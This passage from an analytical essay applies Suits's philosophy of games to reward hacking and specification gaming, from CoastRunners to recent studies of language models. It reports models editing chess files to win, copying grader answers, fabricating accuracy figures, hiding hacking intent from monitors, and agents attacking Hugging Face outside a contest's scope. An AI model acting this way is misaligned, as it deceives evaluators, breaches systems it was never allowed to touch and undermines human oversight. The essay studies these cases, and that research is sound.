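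Surfing fits less easily. Children can't ride a box by pushing themselves along on top of it, so they have no rule against it. The designers had relied on physics to exclude it. Krakovna and colleagues think most such assumptions are details that never occurred to the designer. Their example is a traffic management system, whose designers might assume that the road network's software has no faults for the system to exploit.

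A defender of Suits could answer that golf did not need a rule against balls that home in on the hole until somebody could make such a ball. Similarly, a simulator that makes surfing possible creates a need for a rule against it, which ordinary hide-and-seek never needed, unless the designers correct the physics. This is a reasonable extension of Suits's idea, but it does not cover every faulty environment.

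Dharna and colleagues describe how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the shooting game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, and it could put out fireballs that were beginning to form. None of this works in Doom, so the game needs no rule against it. The problem was that the environment copied the game badly, not that a rule was missing. A formalist could say that the agent was playing the imitation, and playing it well, but the researchers had built the imitation to prepare agents for Doom.

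### Two repairs for one exploit

The StarCraft agents that left the field and let the game's built-in AI fight for them are a harder test for the mapping. The built-in AI also commanded the enemy, so it was then playing both sides. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes an effort to limit the built-in AI's influence on the agents' units so that the agents would find interesting tactics themselves. An example of that influence is that an idle unit normally fights back automatically when attacked.

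The designers fixed the exploit by changing what happened at the boundary, so Dharna and colleagues count it as a flaw in the environment. They add that it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the designers had penalised the agents for the handover instead. This is a problem for the mapping onto Suits, because the agents would have done the same thing in both cases, and whether a game has the wrong goal or lacks a rule should not depend on how somebody later fixes it.

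A better test is whether the outcome the designers wanted came about. These early experiments gave no extra rewards for intermediate steps, and the enemy army did lose. The reward was therefore for the right goal, but the task had no rule against letting somebody else do the fighting. A penalty for leaving the field would have been such a rule, enforced like a two-minute penalty in hockey, even though the programmer would have written it into the reward function. The deduction of 10 in hide-and-seek is a rule of this kind.

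Another exploit in the same benchmark shows the reverse. To help agents learn, its designers also rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields. *SMAClite* (2023) explains that the benchmark divides this damage by the enemy's total health and shields and multiplies by 20, so a team that destroys everything should earn at most 20. But some units' shields grow back. Bonuses aside, if the enemy army has 500 points of health and shields, destroying it once earns 20. If the agents wait for 100 points of shield to grow back and shoot them off again, they earn another 4.

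The agents learned to let enemy units recover instead of finishing them off. The designers could have stopped this by switching off the shields' recovery, which would have changed the environment. But they rewarded damage when they wanted victory, so this is a case of the wrong goal whichever part of the program they changed.

The mapping therefore works if one classifies a line of code by what it does rather than where it appears. A reward function can contain rules about means, and an environment can turn a harmless score into a bad goal. The mapping still has a difficulty that Suits also had with golf. If the designers describe their goal as "a victory won by trained agents", then the handover did not achieve it, and what looked like a missing rule counts as a wrong goal. The distinction between missing rules and wrong goals is useful only when people can describe the outcome without mentioning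 the means, as they can with the defeat of an army.

### The oscillator that was a radio

The last case has both faults. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. The algorithm varies designs and keeps those that score best. Bird and Layzell removed the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's timing, so that the algorithm had to find an unusual solution. The score rewarded any measurable signal, closeness to 25,000 cycles per second, and steadiness.

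One circuit scored almost perfectly, but on an oscilloscope its frequency jumped around. It was using the tracks of the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The test sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second at a time, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the amplified signal was stable enough over that period to pass.

Dharna and colleagues place the radio among the environmental exploits. But Bird and Layzell also blamed the scoring, which rewarded amplifiers even if their output was noise. The outcome test supports their view, because the experiment did not produce a steady oscillation. If a nearby computer had broadcast a perfect wave at the right frequency, the output would have been what they wanted, and the only complaint would have been that the circuit relayed the signal instead of generating it.

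| Case | What earned the reward | Did the wanted outcome occur? | Fault in Suits's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling in CoastRunners | Points | No | Wrong goal |
| Camping in NetHack | Points | No | Wrong goal |
| Hallucinating the Oracle | A symbol on the screen | No | Wrong goal |
| Farming shields in StarCraft | Damage | Not when it could have | Wrong goal |
| Running away in hide-and-seek | Staying out of sight | Yes | Missing rule |
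| Surfing in hide-and-seek | Seeing the hiders | Yes | Missing rule, once surfing was possible |
| Handing over units in StarCraft | Winning | Yes | Missing rule |
| Receiving radio waves | A signal that looked steady briefly | No | Wrong goal and missing rule |

### Seven cases, four verdicts

Baker and colleagues describe another tactic that is useful for comparing the four views, because they had not foreseen it but liked it. In a variant of hide-and-seek, the seekers collected food and the hiders tried to protect it. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers still could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing, while a third followed at a distance and then fetched a box to close the trap. The researchers call the strategy "extremely efficient and effective" and admire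 the teamwork.

In the table below, the rules are whatever the program permits and scores, as Sirlin would have it.

| Case | Rules | Customs | Point | Designer's intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling in CoastRunners | Good play | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming |
| Camping in NetHack | Good play | Depends on the community | Gaming | Gaming |
| Hallucinating the Oracle | Good play | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming |
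| Handing over units in StarCraft | Good play | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming |
| Surfing in hide-and-seek | Good play | No custom | Unclear | Depends on the aim |
| Walling in the seekers | Good play | Gaming | Probably gaming | Good play |
| Receiving radio waves | Good play | Gaming | Gaming, if the point is an oscillator | Depends on the aim |

All of these tactics have the same status under the rules, so the rules cannot explain why researchers welcomed some and patched out others. A formalist could avoid this problem by using a different set of rules. Under NetHack's rules, for example, the hallucinating character never met the Oracle, whatever the checking program recorded. But someone then has to decide that NetHack's rules take priority over the checker's, and neither set of rules settles that.

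The other three views agree about the boat. For an interpretivist, reading CoastRunners as a game about hitting targets would fit the scoring but leave the finish line and the rival boats unexplained. Each of OpenAI's three proposed remedies resembles one of these views. Training the agent on human demonstrations would convey the custom of finishing races, and adding human feedback would convey what the designers want. The third remedy is to train the agent on many similar games so that it infers a "common sense" goal for this one, much as an interpreter works out what a game is about.

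OpenAI also notes that the third remedy could fail. An agent that had played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road never matters much, even where the stakes are higher.

For camping, the answer depends on whose customs apply. People who play NetHack treat points as secondary. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) mentions that some put off gaining experience levels to avoid meeting stronger monsters too early. By players' standards, an agent that stays upstairs collecting points is pursuing the wrong goal. But competitors in a programming contest commonly do whatever the published ranking rewards, and by that custom the teams did nothing unusual.

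No custom covers surfing, since nobody had been able to do it. It is also unclear how surfing relates to the point of hide-and-seek. Getting into a shelter by combining a ramp with a box takes some skill with tools, but that skill works only in a simulator with this fault.

Customs and the designers' intention conflict most sharply in the case of the walled-in seekers. The game's designers were delighted by the trap, but children would be outraged if the others shut the seeker in a cupboard during the count. The trap also seems to defeat the point of the game, because it stops the seekers from using their skill, as Chappell's delivery stopped the batsman from using his.

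The radio separates the views in another way. Engineers do not call a receiver an oscillator, and Bird and Layzell did not change the word's meaning by removing the capacitors. But according to Dharna and colleagues, Bird and Layzell also wanted to know whether artificial evolution could exploit physical properties that nobody had modelled, as natural evolution finds new uses for old structures. The circuit answered that question very well, though it failed as an oscillator, and Bird and Layzell went on to discuss its implications for how new kinds of sensor evolve.

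### Praise and complaint in the same paper

The designer's intention explains these reactions best. The clearest evidence is what Baker and colleagues wrote about surfing. They count it as one of six advances in strategy that the agents made by competing, but near the end of the paper they list it among "unwanted behaviors" and call for ways to build environments without them. A view that gives a single verdict on surfing can explain only one of these responses.

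The researchers wanted to show that competition drives agents to keep inventing strategies, and surfing was striking evidence of this. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted hiding, chasing and fort-building but not surfing, and OpenAI presented surfing as one of several strategies that the team had not known the environment allowed. The researchers also wanted agents in a physically realistic world to learn skills relevant to people, and an agent that depends on a flaw in the physics has not learned such skills. Walling in the seekers served both aims, because pushing and building do not depend on such a flaw.

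Researchers who call a behaviour unwanted are reporting their own intentions, so a view based on intention will almost always fit what they say, and that fit may be weak support for it. But some of them had shown their aims before the unwanted behaviour appeared. OpenAI had put CoastRunners in a benchmark for racing games. *The NetHack Learning Environment* had called it questionable whether the game's score would be enough to train agents to solve the game, a year before teams in the competition camped for points.

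An interpretivist could also account for these results by saying that the real activity was research, and that walling in the seekers showed what the research was about. This is plausible, but it makes the point of the activity the same as the designers' purpose. An umpire can work out the point of baseball from its long history, without relying on any one person's purpose, whereas an arena that a research team built for its own experiment gives an interpreter little to work from besides that team's purpose.

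Intention explains least well how the organisers of the NetHack competition reacted to its results. They had asked for programs that could win the game, and they regretted that many teams pursued the score instead. But they recognised the best neural entry as the winner of its category, despite signs that it stayed on the first level and ended some games early, once it had enough points, to save time. They proposed a ranking for future contests that would better reflect progress.

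The published rules mattered here because people had relied on them. The teams had spent months building programs for the ranking the organisers had chosen, so it would have been unfair to judge them by a different one afterwards. OpenAI's researchers had made no such promise when they trained the boat, so they could dismiss its score as soon as they saw how the boat had earned it.

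## Winning by breaking in: chess and hacking contests

OpenAI trained the boat in CoastRunners to score points and never told it to win the race. Language models take instructions in words, so a researcher can ask one to win. Some models have responded by tampering with the program that ran the game, and people disagree even about whether those models did what the instruction said.

### Seven models against Stockfish

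In early 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, had language models play chess against Stockfish, an engine much stronger than any human player. The models played black and could read and change files on the computer that ran the game. Palisade prompted them to win against a powerful chess engine and suggested that they look around first.

Time magazine, which saw the study before publication, reports that the researchers tested seven models in hundreds of trials between 10 January and 13 February. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models did not try unless the researchers gave them hints.

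While losing one game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the file that stored the position, giving itself an overwhelming advantage, and Stockfish resigned.

Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, told Time that the rates are approximate because companies alter their models without telling users. The team had seen higher rates for o1-preview in preliminary tests but left those results out because the rates later dropped. Palisade says it repeated the experiment with o3, a later OpenAI model, and found a larger effect. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate for o3 as 88% of runs.

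Small changes to the prompt made tampering much more common. Klein reports in the Chess.com article *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never tampered at first. When the researchers added that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", both models tampered more than two-thirds of the time. Neither phrase gives permission to tamper, but both suggest that ordinary play is hopeless.

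### Two readings of "win"

Whether o1-preview met its objective depends partly on what "win" means. The word could mean what Suits called the lusory goal, which is to win by permitted means only. On this reading, o1-preview failed the literal instruction, and we can say so without appealing to implicit intent because "win" already includes following the rules of chess. The case would then not be specification gaming as Krakovna and colleagues define it, since the model did not satisfy its literal objective.

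"Win" could also mean a recorded result, such as a line in the computer's log listing black as the winner. In that case o1-preview followed the instruction as written, and the requirement to play legal moves was implicit.

Ordinary English allows both readings. People say that a cyclist won a race by taking drugs, and also that he didn't really win it. The logical incompatibility thesis, which says that a cheat cannot win, fits only the second remark. Its critics could point out that baseball's records still credit the pitcher Gaylord Perry with his victories, even though he doctored the ball.

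But Perry's case gives weaker support than it seems to for the claim that o1-preview was still playing chess. When Perry threw a spitball, the batter could still hit it. García-Carpintero's lenient version of formalism counts a rule-breaker as playing as long as he remains answerable to the rules. A model that rewrites the position hasn't made a chess move, legal or illegal. It resembles a player who sweeps the pieces off the board and sets up a position he likes better, and even a lenient formalist can say he has stopped playing chess.

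Some models also tried to get moves from another engine, which is a different kind of tampering. Every move may then be legal and the checkmate real, but the player has not shown any skill. Tournaments forbid such help, although it is acceptable on other occasions. For the same Chess.com article, a national master played a computer opponent and followed ChatGPT's advice on every move, with the site's approval. A bare instruction to win leaves it unclear whether such help is allowed.

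The first reading is the better default when a model rewrites the board. If someone asked a friend to beat a chess program and the friend handed back an altered file, most people would say the friend had not beaten the program. The second reading still matters for explaining the behaviour, because training that rewards a recorded result encourages whatever produces that result. If users mean the lusory goal and the training rewards the record, the model can learn the wrong objective even though both are called "winning".

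### Whether the prompt invited it

Many critics thought the study blamed the models for a badly worded task. López's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who objects that "it's anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating for using the moves available. López thinks it more likely that nobody had properly told the models to make only legal moves. In Klein's article, David Joerg of Chess.com similarly calls AI "extremely literal" and says that people who want it to follow their rules must state them.

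The details of the prompt strengthen this objection. The model had open access to the game's files and a suggestion to look around. Nothing indicated that it was in a tournament, or that anyone would treat the result as evidence of its chess strength. It also had no realistic chance of beating Stockfish by ordinary play. A person in that situation might reasonably conclude that the puzzle was about the computer and that the chess was a distraction. Programmers often edit game files for innocent reasons, such as checking that an engine resigns when it should.

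One reply is that o3 still tampered when the researchers removed the suggestion to look around. Most of the models received the same instructions and did not tamper, but this is weak evidence about what the prompt meant, because a model may leave the files alone only because it fails to think of using them. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, also suspected that OpenAI had tightened its models' guardrails. In ordinary use, people also give agents vague instructions and access to their computers, so it is worth knowing what the agents will do, even if the person who wrote the instructions is at fault.

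A newer experiment gives the critics some support. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated a chess test by Dean Valentine in which an agent plays Stockfish and can request moves from a chess engine on the same machine. The original prompt said that the test would measure the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". They changed only this part of the prompt, replacing it with a sentence about measuring the agent's chess ability "with other players".

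| Model | Consulted the engine, original prompt | Consulted the engine, new sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 games, but the drop for GPT-6 Astra, from 18 games to 3, is too large to dismiss as chance. Phan and colleagues argue that the original sentence set an impossible task and left the agent unsure what people expected of it. That may be right, but the new sentence also made the opponent sound easier to beat. The nudges in the Palisade study raised the rate of tampering by making the opponent sound harder to beat, so the drop here may be due to lower apparent difficulty as well as clearer intent.

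The board games in CheatBench avoid more of the problems that critics raised. The agent starts from a winning position in chess or Go, so it can win honestly. The prompt says that the game is part of a tournament to evaluate how well the agent plays. It also encourages the agent to look around the files, which does not count as cheating. The files reveal how to get help from an engine, and no rule mentions engines.

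In these games, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of games, GPT-6 Astra in 25%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93% and Grok 4.7 in 100%. An unclear prompt can't be the whole explanation, because all the models had the same prompt and some never cheated. Phan and colleagues think the context made the limit clear enough, since an interviewer "need not list every prohibited action" to expect independent work.

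### Contests in which breaking in is the task

In a capture-the-flag contest, unlike in chess, players are supposed to attack a computer. The organisers hide a piece of secret text, called a flag, inside a system with a deliberate weakness, and players prove that they broke in by handing in the flag. The important limit is therefore the contest's scope, meaning which systems players may attack and which ways of getting the flag count.

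Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models from seven companies the same 23 challenges, which came from contests held between 2022 and 2024. The agents could run programs and search the web. Two kinds of behaviour counted as cheating:

- searching the web for the flag or for somebody's published solution to the challenge
- looking for the flag or the scoring files on the agent's own machine instead of breaking into the target

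The agent was allowed to read about general hacking techniques. It could also run a command to display the flag as part of an attack on the target, but running the same command on its own machine counted as cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. An AI judge read each record, a program searched for signs the judge had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

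Each model received three prompts. The first did not mention cheating and left the agent free to use all its tools. The second told it to exploit the actual weakness, and not to search for the solution or take the flag from the contest's infrastructure. The third listed the forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure.

| | No rule | Rule stated | Rule with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
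| Challenges passed by cheating | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Challenges passed honestly | 132 | 174 | 174 |
| Tasks with a forbidden web search | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Tasks with probing of the agent's own machine | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The middle column leaves out one model, whose run failed. Without a stated rule, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and the other passed no challenges. GPT-5.4 cheated on eight of the ten challenges it passed. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of the records they examined, but they used narrower definitions, and their prompts may have discouraged cheating.

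Honest passes rose from 132 to 174 when the prompt stated the rule, which suggests that models had sometimes looked up answers they could have worked out. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65% of the challenges when the prompt had no rule and on none under the strictest prompt. The overall fall in cheating is clear, but small differences between models mean little because each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt.

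The 33% figure counts behaviour that no instruction had forbidden, and almost all of it was web searching with a tool that the researchers had supplied. A user who only wanted the flag would have welcomed a published solution, just as Maya would have welcomed somebody else's fix when she needed a working program. Part of the fall after the researchers added the rule may therefore reflect a real ambiguity in the first prompt. The threat in the third prompt may have worked differently, by making cheating less worthwhile.

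The cheating that remained under the other two prompts is harder to excuse. In eight cases the rule appeared in a model's reasoning before the model broke it. Seven models that had not probed their own machines under the first prompt did so under the third, although its wording prohibited that too. Similarly, when Phan and colleagues added an instruction to solve the problem independently, the average cheating score across their benchmark fell from 47.4% to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra but rose slightly for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

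### Breaking out of the contest

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, reports that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. It also reports that they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

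Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They could already generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to check that they had captured each flag in the intended way. OpenAI had apparently not built such a check, but the agents still looked for ways to fake a legitimate capture, such as altering the records of their own actions.

Checking how an agent got the flag, as well as whether it got it, may not be enough to turn a recorded result into a lusory goal, which requires winning within the rules. The check produces another record, and an agent that wants only a passing score can try to falsify that too. It can sometimes produce the evidence of a fair win that the scorer requires without winning fairly.

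### Scope limits that nobody wrote down

If the prompt contains all the rules, the same web searches were good play under the first prompt and violations under the second. This explains why stating the rule could make such a difference. The view works less well for the attack on Hugging Face. A strict formalist could call the barriers around the agents rules, but if whatever the program permits is part of the game, an agent that gets past a barrier has broken no rule. Sirlin would direct the complaint to the organisers. Repairs could sensibly start there, but this does not explain why Hugging Face would also have a complaint.

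Customs can supply limits that the prompt omits, if it is clear which custom applies. People practising on an old challenge may read a published solution when they get stuck, but a contestant who did so during a live contest would be cheating. The first prompt in *Every Model Cheats* did not specify which situation the agent was in. Custom is clearer about other people's computers. Professional security testers get permission for particular systems before attacking them, and they do not treat the absence of a prohibition as permission.

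On the interpretivist view, a contest's limits follow from the skills it tests. Downloading a solution bypasses the skill of finding and exploiting a weakness, so it is out of scope even if no rule mentions it. Probing the scoring system is a harder case, because noticing what a system's builders overlooked is a skill that hackers admire. Russell's procedure is to check whether an act displays the skills that a game tests, and the attack on Hugging Face displayed many of them.

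An interpretivist can reply that each challenge tests whether players can exploit a particular weakness, and the agents had not exploited it. This is correct, but by that standard the attack is no worse than looking up the answer. The more serious objection is that Hugging Face was not part of the contest. In Suits's terms, this is an external reason for the limit, and it would hold even if the attack had been a perfect test of skill. Contest organisers can allow web searches or attacks on their own scorer, but they cannot permit players to break into another company.

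The web searches were cheating if judged by the designer's intention, because the researchers wanted to measure hacking ability and an answer copied from the web is poor evidence of that. NIST, the US government's standards institute, also defines cheating in evaluations as violating the evaluator's intent, whether or not the prompt stated a rule and whether or not the model should have understood what people expected. NIST is concerned that a test may not measure what the evaluator thinks it measures, so calling something cheating need not imply that the model is to blame. This avoids much of the critics' objection to the chess study, which was about blame.

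The definition gives an odd result for the chess study itself, though. Palisade's researchers wanted to find out whether models would tamper with the game, so a model that tampered did not spoil their measurement. Tampering counts as cheating only if we judge it by the purpose the prompt gave the model, which was to win at chess, rather than by the researchers' own purpose. The critics complained that the prompt had not made even that purpose clear.

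## Knowing the rules, accepting them and being released from them

Under NIST's definition, a model can cheat without having understood what people expected of it. Most people use "cheat" more narrowly, for someone who knows a rule and breaks it. For Suits, playing a game also depends partly on the player's attitude to its rules. If gaming an objective is like cheating at a game, perhaps an agent can game an objective only if it has some attitude to the limits it ignores.

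### Triflers, cheats and spoilsports

In *The Grasshopper*, Suits describes three kinds of people who take part in a game without really playing it. Triflers recognise the rules but not the goal, cheats recognise the goal but not the rules, and spoilsports recognise neither, according to The Marginalian's online essay on the book, *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026).

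| | Recognises the rules | Does not recognise the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the goal | Player | Cheat |
| Does not recognise the goal | Trifler | Spoilsport |

In chess, a trifler might make only legal moves but use them to arrange the pawns in a pretty pattern. A cheat might slip a captured rook back onto the board, and a spoilsport might tip the board over. Suits thinks nobody can win by cheating, so the goal a cheat recognises must be the prelusory one, such as trapping the king.

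In *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from his book, Suits imagines what happens when both players cheat. Ivan and Abdul are retired generals who break every rule they can without detection or retribution. For a while this makes their sport more inventive. Abdul hires two men to raise and lower the tennis net, and Ivan replies with a ball that pierces nets.

Their last chess match goes normally for six moves. Then Ivan gives check with an illegal queen move, and Abdul puts the queen in his pocket. Ivan rearranges the pieces into checkmate and announces that he has won. Abdul throws every piece except his own king on the floor and points out that the king is free to move, so Ivan glues it to the board. Abdul frees it with solvent, and the two men fight all night.

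Each man could gain by breaking a rule while the rules still governed most of their play. Once both ignored all the rules, they could no longer agree on what it meant to trap a king, and all Ivan could do was glue the king down. Cheating therefore works only if someone else still follows the rules. When o1-preview edited a file to give itself a winning position, the edit worked only because Stockfish still evaluated the position by the rules of chess and resigned.

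### Where a trained agent belongs

The boat in CoastRunners does not seem to be a spoilsport, because a spoilsport rejects a game that he could have played. The table classes it as one because it recognised neither the goal of finishing the race nor any rule about how to race. But METR, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), points out that the program had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people meant to play it. It could not have known that it was hacking its reward. Suits's categories apply to people who can take up the rules, which the boat could not do.

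Researchers were still right to say that the boat gamed its objective, because they had wanted it to race and it collected points without racing. So gaming an objective, unlike cheating in the ordinary sense, requires no attitude to the rules.

The remedy depends on whether the agent knows what people want. An agent that does not know needs a better reward or more information, but telling it again may not change an agent that knows and goes ahead anyway.

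A language model that can state the rules belongs in the table, but to "recognise" a rule can mean either knowing that it applies or letting it guide one's conduct. Many cheats know the rules very well. Evidence that a model knows them can therefore distinguish it from the boat, but we need evidence about its conduct to tell whether it is a player or a cheat.

Such a model could also be a trifler. Suppose Maya forbids a coding agent to edit her tests, and it spends an hour tidying the comments in her program without looking for the fault. The agent has followed her rule but ignored her goal. A researcher checking only for exploits would find nothing wrong.

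### Asking a model whether it cheated

METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, or about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

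In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code searched the call stack, the computer's record of running functions, for the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled the step the scorer needed to measure the running time.

After o3 produced a plan to hack a task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions matched what the user wanted.

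The ten answers show that o3 could tell what the user wanted. They are weaker evidence about whether o3 considered this when it made the plan, because METR's question drew attention to the user's intention. Similarly, a person absorbed in a puzzle may realize only afterwards that the solution was no use to anyone.

METR also considers the explanation that models may see these tasks as "more like a game" in which finding unconventional solutions is part of the challenge. In that case o3 would be playing by Sirlin's rules rather than cheating, although METR had not meant to set such a game.

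METR's next experiment counts against this explanation. The researchers added different instructions to one task and ran o3 twenty times with each. Telling it to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. A player told not to cheat has little reason to think that cheating is part of the game. When the researchers presented the task as helping scientists do research with real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 attempts. METR admits that these scenarios were contrived in a way the model would probably notice, so o3 may not have believed that anything was at stake.

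Later models have responded better to instructions, as *Every Model Cheats* found, so o3's indifference is not a fixed feature of language models.

People who tried METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who hacked a task the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that. Even so, the rarity of such hacks suggests that a competent reader could see what the tasks were for without a list of forbidden acts.

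One of METR's cases shows the difference between defining gaming by attitude and defining it by results. In a programming task, agents often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere on the computer and wrote code to read them, but no answers were there. Under a definition based on results, the agents gamed nothing because they exploited no gap. METR still counted the attempts as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, though it admits that calling them cheating is debatable.

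### How a model learns that the tests are wrong

An agent may begin training in the boat's position and leave it later. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on problems whose automatic tests had three weaknesses. They gave the model only the problems, with no description of the weaknesses. They used a separate, complete set of tests to measure whether its programs really worked.

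Their example is a list-sorting task. At step 20 of training, the model sorts the list honestly. At step 40, it submits an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with, and treats this as a correct solution. At step 80, it is unsure. By step 140, it writes that the object does not solve the problem but adds, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

To find out whether this pattern was general, they paused training at intervals and asked the model about particular solutions, and two other models scored its answers. The model first got better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, then at predicting what the tests would accept, and then at explaining how to exploit the difference between correct solutions and accepted ones. All three abilities improved before the model began hacking frequently. By the end, it passed 86% of the faulty tests but only 12%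 of the complete ones, down from a peak of 49%.

Late in training, then, the model was exploiting a gap between the tests and the task that it could describe, which brings it closer to Suits's cheat than the boat was. But nobody had told it not to exploit the gap. It had learned that it could pass the tests without doing the task, but it had not learned a rule and rejected it.

Beigi and colleagues also changed the reward during training. When they rewarded the model for passing the complete tests, it visibly hacked less but could still explain the exploits when asked. When they brought back the faulty tests, it soon started hacking again, so its honest behaviour had depended on the reward. Similarly, someone who keeps a rule only while an inspector is watching has not accepted it in Suits's sense, even if they follow it perfectly during the inspection.

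### Reasons without admissions

A benchmark can avoid questions about what a model knew by making honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) sets coding tasks whose tests cannot be passed honestly, so every pass reveals an exploit. This makes exploits easy to count, but a model with no honest way to pass might infer that passing is all anyone wants.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) instead gave 13 models jobs they could do honestly, such as extracting records from a log. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The models wrote out a rationale in 72% of the cases where they used an exploit.

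In one such case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a statistical model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its work and saw that the script never loaded the trained model. It then submitted an empty file and made-up accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

That gives a reason for the exploit without admitting that somebody would object. Thaman thinks models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. The 72% figure therefore shows that many exploits were deliberate, but it does not show how often a model knew it was breaking a rule.

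In another case, o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It listed the files in the task's folder, found an index containing the answers and copied them, which took two commands instead of about eight. The index belonged to the grader, and the instructions did not mention it. A careful assistant might have guessed what the file was for, or might have thought the user had supplied it to save time. When Thaman removed the grader's files, the same agent solved the task honestly, so lack of ability does not explain why it cheated.

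Closing such gaps reduced exploits across the benchmark by 87.7% without lowering the success rate. Engineers can therefore often stop an exploit without first deciding whether the agent was ignorant or dishonest.

Thaman has a separate category for agents that try to crash the grader or exhaust its memory. These agents resemble spoilsports who tip over the board, but Suits would presumably call an agent a cheat if it did this to avoid a bad score, because it would still be pursuing a better one.

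### What a transcript can hide

Most of this evidence comes from what models write. METR and OpenAI checked whether o3's private reasoning matched its visible output. METR wrote instructions for a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3. OpenAI then shared with METR the 15 cases the classifier rated most suspicious and 10 others chosen at random. METR confirmed that the reasoning in the flagged cases discussed hacking, much as the model's visible explanations did.

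METR warned that this openness might not last. If developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking, they also reward it for hacking in ways the monitor misses.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a monitor to penalise a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to hack. When this pressure was strong, the model kept hacking but learned to hide its intention. Anyone relying on the reasoning alone would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

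So a transcript that doesn't mention a shortcut is poor evidence that the model did not know it was taking one. In Thaman's figures, the 28% of exploits without a written rationale may therefore have been just as deliberate as the rest. A transcript that does describe an exploit is more useful, especially if nobody trained the model on what to write there.

### The same exploit with permission

Players can release each other from a rule. In a friendly chess game, one player may let the other take back a careless move. The permission keeps this from being cheating, although the player's hand makes the same movement either way. On an account based on games, permission changes which act a person performs.

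This suggests that permission should affect what a model learns when it is trained to exploit tests. It might learn to do what the instructions allow if the exploit is permitted, but to ignore what people want if the same exploit is a violation.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment close to this in November 2025. Jose and Stastny (2026) describe its design and replicate part of it in *Shallow Beliefs*. The Anthropic team used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Models that learned to hack the tests also began to pretend to share their developers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread of misbehavior from one narrow fault to many others emergent misalignment.

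The team then presented reward hacking as acceptable in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model sees before each task. Models trained with this prompt still learned to hack, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny say this method, which researchers call inoculation prompting, was the most reliable remedy the team tried.

In their own experiment, Jose and Stastny gave an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass the tests by writing the expected answers into its program or by making the program exit before the tests ran. The researchers described these tricks to it in every condition. In the permissive condition, they also told it that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case".

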